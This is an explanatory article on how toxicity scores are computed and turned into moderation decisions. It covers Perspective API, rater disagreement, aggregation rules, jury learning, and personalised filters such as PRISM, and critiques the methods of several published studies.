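# Personalized or uniform toxicity standards in deployed AI systems

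## What a toxicity standard is and whom it affects

Researchers who study online speech call text toxic when people judge it rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning. Websites and AI developers use software to estimate toxicity because they handle far more text than human moderators can read. A toxicity standard is the rule for what to do with that estimate. It may be a single number on a settings page or a written policy that a language model applies. People disagree about which texts should count as too toxic, so they also disagree about whether the company that runs a platform, the groups that gather there, or each reader should set the standard.

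Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A comment that calls another reader an idiot can be toxic without mentioning any group. Researchers often conflate toxicity with hate speech, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*.

### From a text to a score

The best-documented scoring tool is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017. Other programs, such as a newspaper's comment system, send it text and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive someone out of the conversation. Perspective also returns separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

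*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces how Jigsaw turned human opinions into a model that scores toxicity. At least ten annotators, people who rate texts so that a model can learn from the ratings, placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label per comment and trained neural networks to predict the label from the words. A new comment scores higher when it contains words or word combinations that resemble those in comments the annotators rated as toxic.

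Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude *and* likely to drive someone away, but the instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic on either ground. The idea that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts keep some readers engaged while driving others away. If so, part of what Jigsaw defined as a feature of the comment depends on who is reading it.

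A score from Jigsaw's Perspective is meant to estimate the share of people who would find a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. Jigsaw's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, gives the example "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 indicates that eight out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. The evidence for this reading is poor. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, unlike any real comment section, and that the scores do not track how far annotators agree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) showed American raters comments that Perspective had scored at 0.9 or above. The median rating reached "moderately toxic" for only about half of them. Some of that gap, but probably not all, comes from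 the researchers' choice to count "slightly toxic" as benign.

### From a score to a decision

A toxicity score has an effect only when someone attaches a consequence to it. Services usually set a threshold and hide or refuse any text that scores at or above it. A lower threshold is stricter because more text reaches it. Services also use thresholds for milder steps, such as warning the author.

Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for news sites, describes a system with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the software warns the commenter, who can reword it before posting. The revised comment appears as normal if it scores below the threshold; if it still scores above, the software holds it for a moderator to make the final decision. Discourse, which makes forum software, lets each forum's administrators set two thresholds, and suggests about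 0.85 for warning a user and about 0.9 for flagging a post to moderators.

Small differences between these numbers matter. One comment in the survey by Kumar and colleagues read "holy shit, you are perfect!" Perspective scored it at 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic. On a news site using Coral's default, the commenter would get a warning, and if she posted the comment unchanged, it would be held for a moderator. A forum using Discourse's suggested thresholds would publish it immediately.

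Other customers attached different consequences to the scores. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used them to issue warnings or bans, which players could appeal to a human moderator, according to Jigsaw (2021). The *New York Times* used them to sort its comment queue so that moderators could quickly approve the comments most likely to pass. Jigsaw built Tune, a browser extension with a dial that let a reader choose how much toxicity to see on sites such as YouTube and Reddit, while leaving the comments in place for everyone else. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised customers against fully automated moderation because the models would always make some mistakes.

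By early 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool".

Much of the work is moving to prompted language models, general-purpose text models that receive a written instruction along with the text to judge. Replies on Discourse's support forum direct administrators to such a feature and recommend it for its flexibility, since communities can have different needs. Specialised "guard" models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also take their definition of unacceptable text from a prompt. An administrator could write "flag personal insults, but allow swearing", a distinction that adjusting a single threshold cannot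 express. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the prompt therefore chooses the definition, and that people version their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw versioned its models. Jigsaw's wording still appears in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for another Google service, which describes "Toxic" content as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable".

### Filtering posts and writing text

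Perspective began as a tool for judging what people wrote to one another. Around 2021, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023), Jigsaw's engineers noticed spikes in requests. AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wanted to know how toxic their language models were, and some customers asked for scores on millions or billions of pieces of text at once.

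A system that filters posts acts on something a person has already written. If it hides the post, that person loses some or all of their audience. When an AI system writes the text itself, the developer can act earlier, by removing toxic material from the text the model learns from, testing the finished model's output, or training the model to refuse certain requests. If the model refuses, the offensive text is never written, and the user who made the request gets no answer.

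Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective flags African-American English and writing by and about LGBTQ+ people too readily, so a developer who discards whatever it flags will discard a disproportionate share of that writing. The resulting model is worse at understanding and producing it. This is hard to repair after training, and a user cannot repair it by choosing a more permissive setting.

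### Speaker, viewer and target

Kumar and colleagues collected a comment from 4chan, an anonymous message board, that begins "Women can't be responsible for hiring people". Raters judged it to be between slightly and moderately toxic. The speaker is the person who posted it, and the viewer is the person who reads it, for example a man who runs a sales team. The target is women, one of whom might be applying for a job on his team and have never visited 4chan. She is a third-party target, a person attacked in a message that someone else is reading. The community is the board's regular users, and the platform is the company that operates the site.

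If a woman who hires people for a living opened the thread, she would be both viewer and target, and a strict personal threshold could hide the comment from her. The applicant's threshold doesn't help the applicant, because it doesn't change what the manager sees. Perspective would give the comment the same score in both cases, since it receives only the text and no information about who wrote it, who is reading it or whom it concerns.

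The parties' roles change slightly when an AI system is the speaker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel joke about a classmate is the viewer of the answer, and the classmate is its target. If the user then posts the joke to a group chat, the user also becomes a speaker, with new viewers who did not choose how the chatbot behaves.

### How far people disagree

Toxicity standards would not be very contentious if people agreed on which comments are toxic. Kumar and colleagues tested whether they do by surveying 17,280 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated comments in batches of 20, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The survey covered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and each received five ratings.

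All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments. Disagreement on the rest could be as slight as one "slightly toxic" among four ratings of "not at all toxic", but some splits were much wider. When one Twitter user told another that he was "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic", two raters called the comment very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic, and one not at all toxic. Even among comments whose median rating was "not at all toxic", the raters were unanimous on just 28%.

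The 85% figure comes from a sample in which Kumar and colleagues deliberately over-represented comments that people were likely to dispute. In a pilot with 800 comments, raters mostly agreed when Perspective's score was very low or very high and agreed least when it was between about 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers then drew half of the final set from that middle range and left out most of the harmless material that fills real sites. Raters also saw each comment without its thread, so some may have read a joke as an insult, or the reverse. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often people disagree online, but much better evidence that they usually disagree about the comments for which the exact position of a threshold matters.

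The disagreement also varies with people's traits and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds that a participant rated a comment at least "moderately toxic" were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ as for people who did not. If one participant has a 30% chance of rating a comment as toxic, odds 1.64 times as high correspond to a chance of about 41%. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. People who had seen others attacked had lower odds, 0.78 times as high, perhaps because seeing attacks dulls the reaction. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly. A single threshold can therefore seem lax to both a gay reader and a devout one, but the survey doesn't show whether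 they have the same comments in mind.

Kumar and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see each comment themselves and whether it should be allowed online at all. When participants did not want to see a comment, about 70% of the time they also said nobody should be able to post it. In the remaining cases, they were content for other people to see it. A personal filter fully meets participants' wishes in these remaining cases, but only partly when they want the comment banned for everyone. Thirty percent of participants would not have removed any of the comments they rated.

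### Who sets the line

Some scholars distrust the terms "healthy" and "toxic". *Health and toxicity in content moderation* (Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie, 2023) argues that researchers and companies treat them "as if they were measurable categories, rather than metaphors". The words come from medicine and pollution, and they make a contested decision about speech sound like a diagnosis. This lets a platform present itself as treating a disease that critics might say its own design helped to cause. It also gives moderators a justification for deleting a neighbour's post. The paper asks whose interests the terms serve, a question people tend to overlook when toxicity is reported as a score between 0 and 1.

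*Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reports interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, who had no consistent meaning for "toxic". They applied it to a single exchange, a person or a whole group, and one man knew the word only as a description of romantic relationships. In a pilot for their survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic, and around 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language. The word therefore has a common core of meaning, but whether it applies to many other texts is disputed, and somebody has to decide what happens to those texts.

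Under a platform-wide standard, the company applies one threshold or rule to every user of its service. Under a community standard, a group such as a forum, channel or server sets the threshold or rule for everyone in its own space. A viewer-chosen threshold changes only what one user sees, and either that user sets it or software learns it from the user's choices. In the data of Kumar and colleagues, viewer-chosen thresholds matched individual judgements better than a single threshold did.

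## From a spread of judgements to a decision

Ten people may rate the same comment differently, but a filter has to either show it or hide it. Every toxicity standard therefore includes a rule for turning many judgements into one decision, even if nobody has written that rule down. The choice of rule matters because a filter can hide different comments under different rules, even when the ratings are the same.

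### The rating distribution

Let r(i, x) be the rating that rater i gives text x, on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The rating distribution of x is the set of ratings r(1, x), ..., r(n, x) from its n raters. Any single number computed from the distribution, such as its average, loses some of the information in it.

Turning a spread of judgements into a decision can lose information. Suppose ten raters score three texts, and a score of 2 or more counts as an objection.

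| Text | Ratings | Mean | Raters who object | Mean rating among objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 1s | 1.0 | 0 of 10 | none object |
| B | 4, 4, 1, 1 and six 0s | 1.0 | 2 of 10 | 4 |
| C | five 2s and five 0s | 1.0 | 5 of 10 | 2 |

Text A might be a sarcastic remark that everyone finds a little rude, and Text C might be a crude joke that half the raters dislike. Only Text B attacks a group. Two of the raters belong to that group, and they gave the text its 4s. Perhaps it uses a coded slur that most outsiders don't recognise.

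### What a slider might be moving

A settings page might offer a slider from "strict" to "permissive" without explaining what it adjusts. That could be the share of people who object to a text, how severe they find it, or how confident the model is in its prediction. In the example, more people object to C than to B, but the objections to B are much stronger.

A model's confidence in its prediction is separate from how much readers disagree. A model could predict with near certainty that readers will split evenly over text C, but have no basis for predicting their reaction to a slur that wasn't in its training data. A carelessly designed product might report 0.5 in both cases. A personal setting can give each reader what they want when readers are split, but when the prediction is a guess, the setting only lets each user choose what to do with that guess, and a human moderator should probably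 look at the text.

Even the share of objectors is uncertain when few people have rated a text. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that the number of annotators per comment in a Jigsaw dataset ranged from 3 to 4,936. A comment gets a toxicity score of 0.33 if one of three annotators objects, and 0.10 if 100 of 1,000 do. The first score is higher but much less certain, because one objector in three is compatible with almost any level of objection in the wider population (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%).

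Products that blur these quantities lead people to choose settings that don't do what they expect. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes levels called "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most". The guide warns that the filter acts on the probability that a text is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. For example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might consider the slashing worse. A developer who chose "Block few" to stop only the most severe material could therefore block the first sentence and let the second through. A tutorial by The Neural Base makes this mistake when it tells developers that the level will "block only severe cases".

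Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a related service that gives each text separate scores for probability and severity. A filter set in code blocks a text by default if either score reaches the level the developer chose, while a filter set in the web console uses only the probability score. One sample result in the documentation has a negligible probability of hate speech but a low severity. Under the published rules, the strictest setting would block that text in code but not in the console.

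People can misread Perspective's scores in the same way. In an older guide, Coral calls the cutoff a "Toxicity Threshold", which an editor could easily read as a degree of toxicity. Jigsaw offers a separate "Severe Toxicity" score, but according to the documentation quoted on GitHub, it too is a probability. It estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as severely toxic, not how severe the comment is.

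### Five decision rules

Rater i counts as objecting to text x if r(i, x) ≥ t, where t is 2 in the example. Let s(x) be the share of all raters who object to x. If x attacks a group G, let s(G, x) be the share of raters in G who object. Let r̂(v, x) be the rating that software predicts viewer v would give x.

| Rule | Hide text x when | Texts hidden in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean above a cutoff | [r(1, x) + ... + r(n, x)] / n ≥ c | All three if c is 1 or lower; none if c is higher |
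| Majority | s(x) > 50% | None |
| Chosen minority share | s(x) ≥ q | B and C if q is 20%; only C if q is 30% |
| Share within the targeted group | s(G, x) ≥ q | Only B |
| One viewer's own predicted rating | r̂(v, x) ≥ t | A from nobody, B from its two targets, C from five viewers |

The last row assumes that the predictions are correct and that every viewer keeps the cutoff at 2.

No cutoff on the mean can separate the three texts. A platform that wanted to hide B would also have to hide A, which nobody objects to. The majority rule lets B through by eight votes to two. It also lets C through, but only because the vote is tied. A rule that hides a text when at least half the votes are against it would hide C.

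Developers commonly train the model on each text's majority label, so majority voting is often built into a system before anyone sees a slider. If a training set contained text B, the model would learn that B is harmless, and no later setting could recover the two 4s. Who annotates the texts also affects the result. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that crowd workers tend to be young, so a majority vote can hide older people's distinct views on remarks about ageing.

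A minority-share rule gives dissenters more weight, and a platform can decide how much. But it can also give a veto to a few people who are unusually sensitive or who clicked carelessly. The risk is greatest when each text has few ratings. If five people rate a comment, a 20% rule allows any one of them to hide it. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each of 200 comments. After five ratings, the share of objectors had settled close to its final value for 78% of the comments. For the other 22%, five raters would have given a misleading share.

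Counting only the targeted group's judgements picks out text B. People who favour this rule argue that the targets bear the harm and are often quicker to recognise it. A platform would need another rule for texts like A and C, which have no target. The group can also have very few raters, and with only two, the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Using each viewer's predicted rating means deciding separately for each person. The two people targeted by text B no longer see it, while the other eight do. If all ten viewers lowered their cutoffs to 1, text A would be hidden from everyone, B from four people and C from five.

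### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that lets platform operators choose whose judgement should count by setting the make-up of a jury. Software predicts how the jurors would rate a comment, and unlike a real jury they never deliberate. The researchers were responding to the practice of training and testing classifiers on majority labels. They cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test also took account of the people whom the majority had outvoted. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

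The system first learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them has seen, much as Netflix might predict a subscriber's opinion of a film. Gordon and colleagues trained it on ratings from a survey by Kumar and colleagues, which also recorded each annotator's gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The model combines numerical representations of the comment's wording, each of the annotator's groups, and the individual annotator. The individual representation lets it predict that a particular conservative man will rate a comment differently from other conservative men.

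The developer or moderator then describes who should fill the jury's twelve seats, for instance six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws annotators who fit the description at random and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw 100 times. If J(k) is the k-th jury, its score is

m(k) = the sum of r̂(j, x) over the jurors j in J(k), divided by 12,

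and the verdict is the median of m(1), ..., m(100). Taking the median prevents a few odd juries from deciding the outcome. In their tests Gordon and colleagues treated a comment as toxic if the verdict was at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

Suppose that a larger pool of annotators divides over text B just as the ten raters did, so that members of the attacked group give it 4 and everyone else gives it 0.25 on average. If the group has two of the twelve seats, an average jury scores the text at (2 × 4 + 10 × 0.25) / 12, or about 0.9, and the text passes. With three seats, the score is about 1.2, and the jury finds the text toxic. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its verdict.

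The choice of jurors changes whose ratings are counted, but each jury's score is still a mean. Every possible jury would give text A a score of 1.0, which counts as toxic under the cutoff used in the tests, even though no juror rates it more than slightly toxic.

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on comments that ten annotators had rated, treating each comment's ten annotators as a jury. Across 550 juries, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points on the 0–4 scale, compared with 0.41 for a conventional classifier. For individual annotators, jury learning reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.61 and made it more even across groups. The conventional classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while jury learning was off by 0.65 and 0.62.

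The researchers also asked 18 volunteer and community moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and analysed the choices of 16. The conventional classifier's annotators were 74% White. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries, and ten moderators said they had prioritised groups attacked in the sample comments. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

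The 13.6% figure does not isolate the effect of choosing a jury. The conventional classifier was a separate, less accurate model, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the moderators had kept the original mix of annotators. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to run jury learning once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that matched the original pool. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the changed decisions were better. Guerdan and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that the evaluation did not examine moderation decisions on a working platform.

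### Predicting the ratings of the targeted group

A moderator can give jury seats to the people a comment attacks only if she knows who they are. Jury learning can vary the jury from comment to comment, but someone has to write the conditions, such as adding women whenever a post contains "#metoo". In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) worry that a moderator may misjudge whom a comment targets or choose jurors who share her own views, so they built a system that identifies the targeted group automatically.

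One model lists the groups that the text attacks. The researchers trained it on offensive posts in which annotators had marked the targets. The software then looks for annotators whose descriptions match those groups, and a second model predicts how each of them would rate the text. This second model receives a short plain-English description of the annotator, covering traits such as age, race and religion, and experiences such as having been a target of toxic comments. Unlike a model that relies on past ratings, it can predict how someone who has never rated anything would rate the text.

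On Kumar and colleagues' data, the system's estimate of the targeted group's average rating was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. In the cases that matter most for protecting the group, where its members found a text at least slightly offensive, the errors were larger, at 0.80 for the system and 0.96 for the simpler model. Errors of that size can easily move a text across a threshold. The true averages are themselves unreliable, because each comment had only five raters and only one or two of them may have belonged to the group.

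Errors in identifying the target group add to the problem. Fleisig and colleagues labelled 100 comments by hand and found that the model's list of targeted groups was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. When the model misses a group, the system gives the judgement of the wrong people, or of nobody, without indicating an error. The researchers also expect difficulty with texts that set groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group have hurt another, because both groups could count as targets.

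These are good reasons to use the system to flag texts for review rather than to rule on them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest flagging texts where the targeted group and the majority seem to differ, so that a human moderator can decide. They also propose using the predicted variance among raters as a measure of the model's confidence. This again confuses disagreement with uncertainty, since a model can predict with high confidence that people will disagree.

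### What later studies found

Three later papers complicate the results of both methods. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) used the same survey data to predict individual ratings from each annotator's past ratings, demographic traits and answers to questions about life online. Their best model had an error of 0.61, equal to that reported by Gordon and colleagues and lower than the 0.69 of Fleisig and colleagues. When the researchers replaced the annotators' real demographic traits with guesses, three of their four models did almost as well as before, while the error of the best one rose from 0.61 to 0.66.

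Race and gender are an indirect way to find strict or lenient jurors if people's opinions about online content carry most of the same information. A platform could instead ask people whether they consider toxic comments a problem. Targeted groups might still deserve seats on the jury, because the argument for including them rests on fairness as well as prediction.

It is also unclear how much demographic information contributed to jury learning. Gordon and colleagues tested a model given only the text, one also given the annotator's groups, and one given the text, the groups and the annotator's identity. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Demographics* that Gordon and colleagues did not test a model given the annotator's identity without the groups. Without that comparison, nobody can say what the group labels add once the model has learned a particular annotator's habits.

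*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) re-tests jury learning most directly, using five datasets that cover toxicity and other qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Jury learning was often the second-best method, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, which came from the same survey that Gordon and colleagues had used. This poor result was for errors in predicting individual ratings, compared across demographic groups. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text, jury learning performed about as well as their own model.

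The two studies are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and rebuilt jury learning around a different language model. The annotators in their training and test sets for toxicity also overlapped by only 40%, so the system often had to predict ratings by annotators whose individual habits it had not learned. If that explains the drop, the problem is serious for a platform that wants to predict how new users will react, but modest for one that draws its juries from known annotators.

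Xu and colleagues also tried replacing human raters with general-purpose language models, asking each model to answer as a person of a given age, race and education. On the toxicity data, the best of the four models was off by 0.93 points, only slightly better than the 1.05 from giving every text the dataset's average rating. The researchers advise against using such answers in place of real people's judgements.

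### Why one dial cannot serve two orderings

The mean, the share of objectors and a jury's verdict all give a text the same score for every user. A platform can still let users choose their own thresholds on that score. Kumar and colleagues modelled personalisation this way, fitting a separate threshold on Perspective's score for each participant. This works when people agree on which texts are worse and differ only in how much they will tolerate.

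A shared score with personal thresholds fails when two people rank the same texts in opposite order. Text B's two targets rated it 4. Suppose both were among the five people who gave text C a 0. One of them, Maya, wants to hide B and see C. Tom, who gave B a 0 and C a 2, wants the reverse. Maya's threshold must be above C's score but no higher than B's, so B must score higher than C. Tom needs C to score higher than B, so no shared score can satisfy them both, however accurately it reflects public opinion.

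With a dial based on the share of objectors, B scores 20% and C scores 50%. Maya has to set her threshold at 20% or lower to hide B, which also hides C. Tom can hide C and keep B by choosing 30%. With a dial based on the mean, both texts score 1.0, so neither user can hide one without hiding the other. A dial that gave extra weight to severe objections could put B above C. Maya could then hide B and keep C, but Tom could no longer hide C without also hiding B.

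How often this happens is uncertain. Gordon and colleagues note that raising or lowering a shared score by a fixed amount for each annotator makes its predictions far more accurate. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about strictness, which a single adjustable setting can handle. Some of the rest may be carelessness rather than a different ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier ratings, which would help distinguish the two.

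Setting a separate threshold for each category of content helps in some cases. Google lets developers do this for harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, so a person who dislikes sexual jokes and one who dislikes racist jokes can have different settings. But this requires people to agree on which category a text belongs to, and participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. People can also rank texts differently within a category. If one viewer finds an antisemitic joke worse than a misogynistic one and another finds the opposite, a single hate-speech threshold cannot suit them both.

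A platform could instead learn several orderings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models the perspective of each cluster, and a platform could match each viewer to the nearest one. It could go further and predict each viewer's own ratings, so that r̂(v, x) can rank texts differently for each v. Maya and Tom could then both have what they want, but the platform would need to know much more about them than the one number a slider gives it. To learn how each of them ranks texts, it would need past ratings, survey answers or a record of what they have chosen to hide.

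## Predicting what one user would find toxic

To identify and hide content that a particular user would object to, a service can give her a slider, ask her to rate examples, track which posts she flags, or let her describe in writing what she doesn't want to see. These methods require different amounts of effort from her and make different mistakes. Several published results are also weaker than they appear.

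### A personal threshold on a shared score

With a slider like the one in Jigsaw's Tune extension, the user sets a single number, but she has to guess how a value of 0.6 will affect the posts she reads.

A user's threshold cannot correct mistakes in the score itself. Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective gave a comment containing "nofuckingbody" a score of 0.21, but 0.93 once they put spaces between the words. To hide the unspaced version, a user who dislikes swearing would need a threshold so low that it also hid many harmless comments. The researchers also examined 100 comments that participants had found far more toxic than Perspective did, and 39% of them were attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. A threshold therefore gives less help to a user who most wants to avoid such attacks than to one who wants to avoid profanity.

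Kumar and colleagues nonetheless report that personal thresholds improved accuracy by an average of 86% in relative terms, from 0.37 with one shared threshold to 0.68 with a threshold for each participant. The 0.37 is strangely low, since tossing a coin for each comment would be right about half the time.

The shared threshold did so badly because the researchers chose it to maximise a measure called F1, not accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. F1 combines precision, the share of hidden comments that the viewer wanted hidden, with recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught:

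F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 does not count the comments a filter correctly leaves visible, so a filter that hides far too much can score higher than a more selective one.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides all 20 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Hides 8, including 3 she objects to | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Hides nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

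Hiding everything has the best F1 and the worst accuracy. The shared threshold seems to have hidden nearly everything, since its reported precision was 0.35 and its accuracy 0.37.

Kumar and colleagues do not report how a filter that hid nothing would have scored, but this can be estimated from their figures. If the comments hidden by the shared threshold were at least as likely to be unwanted as those it left visible, the reported precision and accuracy imply that the threshold hid at least 93% of comments and that participants objected to about 35% of the comments they rated. Hiding nothing would then have been right about 65% of the time, roughly three percentage points less than personal thresholds.

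This estimate is rough because the published details are inconsistent. The paper rates every shared threshold from 0.18 to 0.49 as equally good, yet about a third of the comments in the survey scored below 0.49 and would have stayed visible at that setting. It also defines a positive label as a comment the participant wanted to see, but its interpretation of the results makes sense only if positive means a comment the participant did not want to see. Participants could also answer "It depends on the context", and the paper does not explain how it counted that answer.

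Even the small remaining gain may not be real. Kumar and colleagues describe no separate ratings for testing, so they appear to have fitted each threshold to a participant's 20 or so ratings and then measured its accuracy on the same ratings. Doing so overstates the accuracy of any personal threshold. If a participant had answered by tossing a coin, the threshold that best fit her 20 answers would match about 13 of them on average, or 66%, but only half of her next 20. The researchers selected thresholds by F1, so the inflation in their result will differ from this example, but it could still be substantial with only 20 ratings per participant.

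For 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0.0, which hides every comment. The participant in the table could get 0.0 even if she wanted to read some comments, as long as her objections had little to do with Perspective's scores. Hiding everything would then give her a better F1 than any middle setting. The researchers assigned a threshold of 1.0 to anyone who had rejected no comments. Those participants get almost perfect accuracy automatically, whereas the shared threshold had been hiding most of what they saw. Part of the 86% therefore comes from switching the filter off for people who had rejected nothing. Even so, 28.5% of participants did no better with their own threshold than the overall accuracy of 0.37.

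A sensibly chosen shared threshold would also have been harder for personal thresholds to beat. In another test on the same comments, Kumar and colleagues used a Perspective score of 0.75 to predict whether the median rater would call a comment at least "moderately toxic". Weighting their results by the number of comments in each score range gives an accuracy of about 72%. This is not directly comparable with the 68%, because predicting a median differs from predicting one person's wishes, but 0.37 is clearly not the best shared threshold. A fair test would set each person's threshold using some of their ratings, measure its accuracy on the rest, and compare it with the most accurate shared threshold and with no filter at all.

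### Group membership and individual history

A service could ask users for demographic information instead of collecting ratings. Kumar and colleagues tested this by fitting a threshold to each demographic group. Accuracy ranged from 0.36 when they grouped users by race to 0.44 when they grouped them by age, which is 2.7% lower to 20.6% higher than with the shared threshold. All of these accuracies are well below the estimated 0.65 for hiding nothing, so the F1 problem affects them too.

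Grouping people by LGBTQ+ status did not change prediction accuracy, even though LGBTQ+ participants had much higher odds of calling a comment toxic. This can happen when members of a group differ so much from one another that the group's average poorly predicts any one person's judgment.

The alternative is to learn from each person's past ratings. *Dealing with Disagreements*, by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, describes a neural network that processes text the same way for every annotator but has a separate output for each, trained on that annotator's ratings. The model can learn that one annotator objects to swearing and another to jokes about religion. Unlike a slider, this design can rank the same texts differently for each person.

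A model with a separate output for each user needs ratings from everyone it serves. A new user who hasn't rated anything has no output, and the output for someone who has rated ten posts is trained on very little evidence, some of which may be careless clicks. A platform would also have to add outputs as people joined and retrain them as people changed their minds. The design suits a fixed panel of annotators much better than millions of users.

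Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual annotators' toxicity ratings. They added layers to the model that annotators from the same demographic group shared, and found no significant improvement. The paper's title, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, refers to the mistake of inferring a person's behaviour from the average behaviour of their group.

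Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues trained large language models on the same kind of task. Demographic descriptions improved the predictions, but mostly because the models used them to learn the habits of particular annotators. If only one annotator in a dataset is a nonbinary graduate over 60, that description identifies that person, and the improvement would not carry over to a new user who fits the same description.

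These results fit Jaggi and colleagues' finding that guessed demographic traits worked almost as well as real ones in most of their models. For a personal filter, a few of the user's own judgements are probably more useful than her race, religion and sexuality together. Those judgements are also harder to get, because she has to read unpleasant comments to provide them.

### Learning from flags: the PRISM framework

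Some systems are designed to collect those judgements while people use a site. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called PRISM, unrelated to the PRISM dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The user flags posts she finds offensive or overwhelming, and the software adjusts her filter.

The user's profile covers ten dimensions of harmful content, including insult, violence and dehumanisation. For each dimension, it stores a threshold, a weight for how much that dimension should matter, and a measure of confidence in the profile. A new user starts with the population median.

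When a post arrives, a language model acting as manager compares it with the user's profile and calls on one or more of three "experts": a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. All are the same model with different instructions. The experts assess how severe the post is, given the user's sensitivities. If they disagree, the manager can consult a "ghost", another copy of the model that answers as the user might. A final copy combines the answers and decides whether to hide the post.

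The learning rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Let t be the user's threshold on one dimension, s the severity of the post on that dimension, and n the number of posts she has rated so far, where posts she saw and did not flag also count. The learning rate is

α = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − n/100),

and stays at 0.1 once n passes 100. If she flags a post and s is below t, or leaves it unflagged and s is more than 0.1 above t, the threshold becomes

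new t = (1 − α) × t + α × s.

In all other cases it stays where it is.

Suppose a user's threshold for violence is 0.40 and she doesn't flag a post with a severity of 0.80. If this is her 20th rating, α is 0.26 and the new threshold is 0.74 × 0.40 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.504. Two more such posts would raise it to about 0.64. Under this rule, her silence counts as tolerance, but she may have scrolled past without reading, been too upset to respond, or decided that flagging was pointless.

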